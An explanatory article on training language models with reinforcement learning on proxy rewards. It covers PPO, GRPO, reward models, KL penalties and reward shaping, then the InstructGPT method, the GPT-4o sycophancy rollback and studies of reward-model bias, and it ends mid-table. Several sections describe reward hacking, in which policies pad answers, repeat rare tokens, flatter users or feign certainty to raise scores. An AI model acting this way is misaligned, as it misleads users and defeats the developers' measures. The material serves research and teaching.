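# Training language-model agents with reinforcement learning on proxy rewards

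## How a policy is trained on a proxy reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, it receives a number (the reward) that measures how well the attempt went, and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. Researchers developed these methods largely on games and simulated robots. Since about 2019, developers have also used them on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training on a large body of text sets the initial probabilities, and reinforcement learning shifts them towards text that gets a high reward.

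The helpfulness of an answer or the quality of a research plan has no built-in score like the points in a video game, so developers train on a proxy reward, a score they can compute and hope will track what they care about. The score may come from a network fitted to human choices, from another language model acting as judge, or from a program. The training algorithms, chiefly proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its relative group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adjust the policy to increase this score whether or not it still tracks the developers' goal.

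### The training loop

When the prompt is a school arithmetic problem, the model in training writes a complete attempt, from the first token to the final answer. Practitioners call the model the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, and they call the attempt a rollout. A reward function then scores the rollout, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm subtracts the expected score for this problem from the actual score, and the difference is called the advantage. It then updates the network's parameters slightly, making the tokens of a better-than-expected rollout more probable and those of a worse-than-expected rollout less probable. This loop repeats thousands of times, each time with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

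Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, trains the model to imitate finished text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and only receives a score for it. The policy can therefore find solutions that no demonstrator supplied, but it can also find high-scoring text that no designer thought to rule out.

### States, actions and returns

The general theory describes a task by states, actions and rewards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models after pre-training, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from some moment on:

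$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

A text generator fits this scheme in two ways. In the first, the prompt is the only state and the whole response is a single action, which makes it a bandit problem. In the second, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Implementations mostly use the second, but they set γ to 1 and give the score as the reward only at the end, so the return from every token is the final score.

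An agent that calls tools looks more like the thermostat. It writes a search query or a line of code, a search engine or an interpreter returns output, and the agent's next action depends on the text so far, including that output. The state is then the prompt, the policy's own tokens and all the tool output so far. Implementations leave the tool's tokens out of the update because the policy did not choose them. A single score may arrive only after a long run of calls, and the difficulty of determining which calls earned it is known as the credit-assignment problem.

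### The policy gradient

Nearly everything in this family of algorithms elaborates one line:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action *a* in state *s*. The gradient of log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The advantage *A* sets the size of the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the step. The expectation is an average over rollouts, in practice the few hundred or few thousand in the current batch.

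Using the raw return in place of the advantage gives the correct gradient on average, but the estimate is very noisy. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 10 and 11. With raw scores, the update pushes both up almost equally, and the preference for the second emerges only after many samples. If the algorithm first subtracts a baseline of 10.5, the weights become −0.5 and +0.5, so the update pushes the first answer down and the second up. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the variance of the estimate.

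The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out when the sum is differentiated because they do not depend on θ. The reward enters the gradient only as a multiplier, so it does not have to be differentiated. Any procedure that returns a number can therefore serve as a proxy reward, including a neural network, a human vote or a suite of software tests.

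### PPO: the ratio, the clip and the value network

Rollouts are expensive, and the plain policy gradient uses each batch for a single update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted several updates from each batch without the destructively large policy changes that such reuse often causes. Their method keeps track of how far the policy has moved since it collected the data, through the probability ratio

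$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that the action is now one and a half times as probable as when the old policy sampled it. PPO then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at the edges of the interval. Let ε be 0.2, the ratio 1.5 and the advantage +1. The unclipped term is 1.5, the clipped term is 1.2, and the minimum takes the smaller, so the action counts as 1.2. A further rise in its probability would still count as 1.2, so the gradient for that token is zero and the update leaves it alone. The other combinations work out like this:

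| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Counts as | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

The gradient vanishes only where the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction, and the full gradient still applies where it has moved the wrong way. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further, but updates on other tokens can still move that ratio outside the clipping range. On the first update of each batch, the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect.

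Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best variant that penalized policy change instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task training ended far worse than a random policy. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, so the results explain why PPO caught on in robotics but are weak evidence that it is the right choice for a language model.

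PPO gets its advantages from a second network, the value network, usually another copy of the language model with a single number as output. At each token it predicts the return still to come, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Lambert gives an illustration in which a response finally scores 0.73. The value network predicts 0.45 at the first token shown, then 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and at last 0.73. In the simplest version the advantage is the gap between outcome and prediction, so the first token gets +0.28, the second +0.18, and the last gets nothing, because by then the outcome was no surprise. Most implementations use a smoother estimate built from the step-by-step residuals

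$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

but the purpose is the same: to give different tokens different amounts of credit. The price is a further large network to hold in memory and train, and Lambert remarks that research has not settled how best to build a value function out of a language model.

### GRPO: comparing rollouts with each other

GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, does away with the value network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of response *i* is

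$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), used here, divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses. Software that divides by one fewer would give advantages of ±0.87. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced along with the rest. The ratio and the clip are the same as in PPO.

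If all four rollouts score the same, no reward differs from the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If just one rollout in eight succeeds, it receives an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the other seven receives about −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to drop the division for that reason. Lambert points out that dropping it has a drawback, since a lone correct answer to a hard problem may be just the signal one wants to amplify. The advantage does not depend on why the lone rollout scored well, so a rollout that exploits a newly found flaw in the reward gets the same +2.6.

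Later variants mostly change how clipping works. Group Sequence Policy Optimization computes one ratio per response instead of one per token, on the argument that the reward also applies to the whole response. CISPO limits the weight of each token's update without setting it to zero, so that rare but important tokens still contribute to training.

### Fitting a reward model to choices

A short program can compute the reward for a maths problem with a known answer. Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence, but people can say which of two drafts they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train a reward model, which scores responses. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number at the last token of the response.

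The link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a rater picks response *c* over response *r* to

$$P(c \succ r) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

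$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient that corrects them is more than seven times as large. Lambert notes that practitioners commonly train on the comparison data for only one pass because the model overfits with more.

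The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, rescaled its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs. The reward model also assumes that a single number per response can explain all the raters' choices. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, and training produces a compromise between them.

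### The KL penalty

A reward model has seen only the kind of text in its comparison data. The policy can drift to text of a quite different kind, for which the scores are guesses. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, most often the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* the reward becomes

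$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here *h*ₜ is everything that stands before the token *y*ₜ, prompt included, and each term of the sum is the log-ratio for one token.

If the reward model gives a response a score of 2.0, the coefficient β is 0.1, and the log-ratios sum to 5, the reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A sum of 5 means that the current policy is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to write this response as the reference policy. A response with a score of 1.8 and a log-ratio sum of 1 would get a higher reward, 1.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7.

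The sum for a single response can be negative, but its average over many responses from the current policy approaches the KL divergence. The penalty is largest where the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in PPO, which applies the reward model's score at the end of the response and a share of the penalty at each token. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's output close to the samples on which the reward model was trained, though how well this works in practice has to be measured.

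The KL penalty and PPO's clip are easy to confuse because both compare two versions of the policy. The clip compares the current policy with the one that generated the current batch, so its reference point changes with every batch. If each of ten batches raises a token's probability by a fifth, the probability rises about sixfold without ever triggering the clip. The KL penalty compares the current policy with a fixed starting point, so it grows as slow drift accumulates.

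Standard GRPO adds the KL term to the loss separately instead of subtracting it from the reward. Many developers who train on checkable answers omit the term. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematical reasoning, scores rollouts with a rule-based verifier and omits the penalty. This makes some sense because a rule that compares final answers isn't trained on comparison data, so the policy has no such data to drift away from, although the rule can still accept outputs it should reject.

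### Reward shaping and the potential theorem

A policy learns slowly when it is rewarded only at the end of a long task, because every failed attempt gets the same zero reward. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The policy can then learn to collect these rewards instead of completing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported on an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal and earned extra reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward repeatedly.

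Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of payment that avoids this. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a task in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, the state's potential (minus the distance to the goal, for instance). For a step from state *s* to state *s′*, add to the original reward

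$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy under the new reward is then also the best policy under the old one, and the reverse holds too.

The reason is a telescoping sum. Along a rollout through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

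The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. After *T* steps, all that remains is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If γ is below 1, Φ is bounded, and the task never ends, then the first of these terms approaches zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their order does not change.

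The proof also depends on several conditions. The discount in *F* must equal the discount in the return, or neighbouring terms won't cancel. The potential may depend on the state but not on the action, and a state must have the same potential when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. When rollouts end, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, so end states need a potential of zero. Otherwise, the agent is rewarded for stopping in a state with high potential. The course notes *Inverse RL* include a related condition. Their definition covers every state when γ is below 1, but excludes the absorbing state in which every rollout ends when γ equals 1.

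As a numerical example of the difference, suppose an agent starts in a state called *far* and can step to *near*. From *near* it can step back to *far* or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9 and no shaping, the direct route has a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and going back and forth has a return of 0.

Adding a plain progress bonus of 1 for each step from *far* to *near* raises the value of the direct route to 3.7. Going back and forth between the two forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, which comes to 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Without discounting, the loop's total reward would be unlimited.

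A potential difference can replace the bonus, with Φ(*near*) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The step forward then gives a reward of 0.9. The step back gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. A round trip therefore adds nothing to the return, however often the agent repeats it. The direct route has a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, the same as without shaping. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) start from the undiscounted version of this intuition, that a bonus must sum to zero around any closed loop. Setting the negative shaping rewards to zero removes the protection against looping, because it turns the potential difference back into a progress bonus.

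*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Except for positive linear rescaling of the reward, any other form of added reward makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks, so one can't be sure it is safe without knowing more about the task. A progress bonus can still be safe in a task that contains no profitable loop.

The theorem concerns only the best policy, and a finite training run may stop well short of that. It does not guarantee faster learning, because a useless potential meets its conditions as easily as a helpful one. It also leaves any mistakes in the original reward in place, since the policies that were best under that reward remain best. A language model never returns to an earlier state, because its text only grows, but it can still pad a solution with easy steps that each earn a bonus. The same cancellation would make this padding worthless.

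### Two ways for a reward to be wrong

A reward is misspecified if it ranks some worse behaviour above some better one even when it is computed exactly as its designers wrote it. The bicycle bonus was misspecified because riding in a loop earns more reward than arriving, even when the program measures progress perfectly.

A proxy can also fail when the designers choose the right thing to measure but the judge scores it wrongly. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because quirks of reward-model training give such text a high score, though no rater ever preferred it. If a perfect judge applying the same written standard would eliminate the problem, the fault is in the judging, and more data or a better judge might fix it. If the problem would remain, somebody has to change the standard.

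A reward model trained on human comparisons can have both a misspecified target and prediction errors. Preference data may give too much weight to warmth and agreement and too little to accuracy. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would then reward flattery, so a reward defined as "what raters choose" is misspecified if the aim was to help users. An actual reward model also makes errors in predicting those choices.

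Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. Either fault makes it possible. The term does not imply intent, because an update that reinforces whatever scored well will reinforce this behaviour too. Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls. Typically, both rise at first. Hacking can begin while both are still rising, as long as real improvements outweigh its effect on the true objective.

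An over-optimised policy can score very well on the proxy, even on prompts it has never seen, but its higher scores no longer reflect progress towards the goal. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. The training curve cannot show over-optimisation because it tracks only the proxy. Detecting it requires a reference reward, a more trusted score that is not used in training. Experimenters call this the gold reward when they define it as the truth. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned model of preferences is always an inexact target. That may be too strong for a short run that stops in time, but over-optimisation is to be expected when a capable optimiser keeps going.

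### What a language model can supply

Language models now stand on both sides of the loop, as the policy and as the source of its reward. They supply reward in five main ways:

- A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which goes straight to the training algorithm.
- A language model compares two outputs, or two moments of an agent's behaviour, and names the better one, after which a Bradley–Terry fit turns many such verdicts into scores.
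- A language model checks a response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that prompt, and the weights of the criteria it judges met add up to the reward.
- A language model writes code that computes the reward from the state of the environment, so that during training only the code runs and any mistake in it is a misspecification.
- A language model reads what an agent has found so far, and the probability it then gives to the known correct answer, or the change in that probability from one step to the next, serves as the reward.

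## A reward model of human preferences: InstructGPT and the GPT-4o rollback

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was good at continuing text and poor at following instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the largest version replied with three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. In 2025, OpenAI was still training ChatGPT in the same order as InstructGPT, with supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning on reward signals.

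### Demonstrations, rankings and PPO

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings of responses matched the researchers' rankings. These labellers wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked language models' answers to others.

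| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent in by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a model answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs, and each pair is one comparison for the Bradley–Terry loss. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update prevented the overfitting.

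The policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but all three trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable. Using one would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO, since the value network started as a copy of the reward model. Before PPO began, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero.

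PPO then maximised the KL-penalised reward *R*(*x*, *y*) plus one new term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

The reference policy for the penalty was the model after supervised fine-tuning. The new term, in which *z* is a passage from GPT-3's pre-training data, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. (The paper writes γ for κ, which would clash with the discount factor.)

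The KL penalty is mild, with a coefficient β of 0.02. A log-ratio of 50 lowers the reward by one point, which in a 200-token response corresponds to making every token about 28% more probable than it was before this training. Training used 256,000 rollouts, so each prompt came up about eight times. The whole procedure needed less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

The pre-training term was added because plain PPO made the model worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Mixing in pre-training text, with κ at 27.8, reduced the drop on every test, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β instead cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores, presumably because the penalty is computed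 only on responses to customers' prompts and doesn't directly constrain the model on other text.

### What the comparisons taught, and what they left out

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output 85 ± 3% of the time over that of GPT-3 of the same size, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's output to that of the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks that should draw only on a supplied text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no less without that instruction. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

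The 85% preference for InstructGPT comes from the same kind of judgement that trained the reward model, so it mostly confirms that PPO raised what it was trained to raise. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited labellers who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. The reward model generalised fairly well, predicting the choices of labellers whose data it was trained on 72.4% of the time and those of new labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which leaves little room for a model to do better.

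The larger gap was between the labellers' instructions and OpenAI's own aims. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness above truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, saying that truth and harmlessness are "what we really care about". OpenAI therefore knowingly trained on a reward that was misspecified by its own final standard, because the researchers had put off the hard question of when a model should refuse.

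OpenAI also asked labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this unintentionally taught the reward model to favour hedging in general. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there is no way to predict it accurately and listed the unknown factors.

### A flipped sign and summaries that got worse

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), the OpenAI paper that supplied much of InstructGPT's method, describes a worse failure. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, the policy kept writing fluent English while it optimised for the lowest ratings. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon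 wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

The human data and the reward model were both sound here. The result was so bad because the reward model accurately predicted what people hated most. A person reading a few samples during the run would have caught the error at once.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied how far PPO could move the policy from the supervised model. After light optimisation, raters preferred the summaries to the supervised model's. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually summaries with higher scores were worse. Ouyang and colleagues said they added a KL penalty to InstructGPT's training to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

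### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

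OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April, calling the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In a passage reproduced in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The second account, dated 2 May, describes the reward in more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself,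 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The post gives no weights or formula, but a weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.66 to 0.50. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. Testing the thumbs signal at a low weight would have shown nothing alarming, but a second change that also diluted the primary signal could then have made the flattering answer win.

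It is unknown how much of the shift the thumbs signal caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report a training run without that signal.

The evidence before launch pointed in two directions:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those that counted towards a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.
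- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not flag sycophancy as such, and some were more worried about tone and style.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the numbers and launched because users had responded well. It now says this was the wrong call.

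OpenAI gave the A/B result too much weight. It says those tests measure thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. The new reward signal was also built from thumbs up and down, so a policy that had learned to collect thumbs up would do well on that measure whether or not its answers were good. The test therefore could not serve as a reference reward for this fault. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on users' immediate approval or on a benchmark chosen in advance, and OpenAI overruled them.

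After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for users, said it would give more weight to spot checks, and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. These changes all concern testing, release and communication, and the post does not say what OpenAI did to the reward.

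### Biases in five reward models

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's reward signals, but they can download reward models that other developers have published. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested five of them. One was DeBERTa, an older model from the OpenAssistant project. The other four, one from AllenAI and three from the Skywork family, ranked at or near the top of RewardBench2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores a good response above bad ones.

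To measure length bias, the researchers generated a wrong answer to each school maths problem, a correct answer of about the same length (some 170 to 180 words), and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. To measure sycophancy, they added a wrong suggestion to user questions that the reward model got right without it. The table gives percentages.

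| Reward model | Picks the short correct answer | Picks the padded correct answer | Picks the padded answer after correction | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 | 63.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 23.7 |

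DeBERTa does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of the same length, and it rewards padding. The developers of the four newer models curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, but on these problems they overcorrected, and the models often score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. This reversal may not hold everywhere. On the varied prompts of RewardBench2, all five models still tend to give longer responses higher scores, though this is hard to interpret because a longer response is sometimes better.

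Reward models since InstructGPT have also been found to penalize hedging rather than reward it. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of the correct answer but not the wrong one, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. The models also generally scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it had good grounds.

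According to the study, the remaining two biases had not been described in reward models before. One concerns the order of options in a question. DeBERTa favours the correct answer when it is listed last, and the other four models favour it when it is listed first. On one set of maths questions, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with position by a standard deviation of nearly 28 points, while the accuracy of the best newer model barely varied on general-knowledge questions.

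The other is a preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlations were weak, around 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Fein and colleagues interpret this as contamination by style. They may be right, but Qwen2.5 may also write better answers than some of the older models in the panel, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

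### Subtracting a bias from the score

Their correction leaves the reward model's training alone. Inside the network, a response ends up as a long list of numbers, a vector *h*, from which the output layer computes the score. The researchers average this vector over padded answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one. The result, *p*, is a direction that stands for padding. They then remove it from every new response:

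$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α to 1 removes that direction completely. If the output layer is linear, with weights *w*, the score changes by −α(*p*·*h*)(*w*·*p*). Suppose the model penalises padding, with *w*·*p* = −0.5, and that *p*·*h* is 4 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one. With α = 1, the padded answer gains 2 points and the concise one gains 0.5, so the correction removes the 1.5-point penalty that the padded answer had relative to the concise one.

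This worked well for length, as the table shows, and for hedging, where the average penalty fell almost to zero. It helped only some of the models with the order of options. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by less than a point. The strength α can matter a lot, however. In a related test of whether the scores favour high stated confidence only where the answer is right, α = 1 raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to almost zero. α = 1 was too strong for both Llama-based models.

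The correction failed on sycophancy. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on one benchmark, it cut the rate of siding with a mistaken user from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut the rate of accepting a user's correct suggestion, on questions the model had got wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. A linear classifier could not cleanly separate good agreement from bad in any of the five models, so removing the direction for agreement removes both. The correction also failed on style, which a classifier could detect but no single direction captured.

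Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores. Their closest test had a reward model pick the best of 64 answers to a maths question. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the four stronger reward models barely changed. It is still unknown whether the correction would help over thousands of PPO updates, during which the policy could learn to exploit another weakness in the reward model.

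### Bounding the reward in PPO

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested their remedy in PPO. It leaves the reward model unchanged and alters the reward passed to the training algorithm. In several of their runs, the policy's win rate against the supervised model had collapsed once the proxy reward passed a certain level, about 6 in one set of runs. Scores above that level were no longer a measure of quality.

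Very high scores also destabilize training. Large rewards make returns vary widely, so the value network predicts them less accurately. The advantages become erratic, and the policy takes steps that are too large. Fu and colleagues conclude that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise steeply at first, where scores are still trustworthy, and flatten out later.

The sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model has this shape. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), scores the policy's response, scores a response to the same prompt from the supervised model, and passes the difference through the sigmoid:

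$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. If there are several reference responses, PAR averages the probabilities. One reference response was enough in the experiments, but PAR did much worse with none.

If the reference response scores 1, a policy response that also scores 1 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 3 gets 0.88. Responses that score 7 and 9 get 0.9975 and 0.9997. Raising the score from 1 to 3 therefore adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 7 to 9 adds about 0.002. The KL penalty also has more effect relative to these gains when scores are high. At the coefficient Fu and colleagues used, 0.005, an increase of 0.43 in the log-ratio cancels the gain from 7 to 9. Without the sigmoid, it would take an increase of 400.

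They compared PAR with plain PPO and seven other remedies on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. The figures below are length-adjusted win rates against the supervised model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the responses.

| Method | What it does | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Win rate at the best checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
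| Plain PPO | uses the raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| Clip | keeps the score within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
| Mean–std | subtracts the running mean, divides by the standard deviation | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Min–max | rescales by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 | 69.0 |
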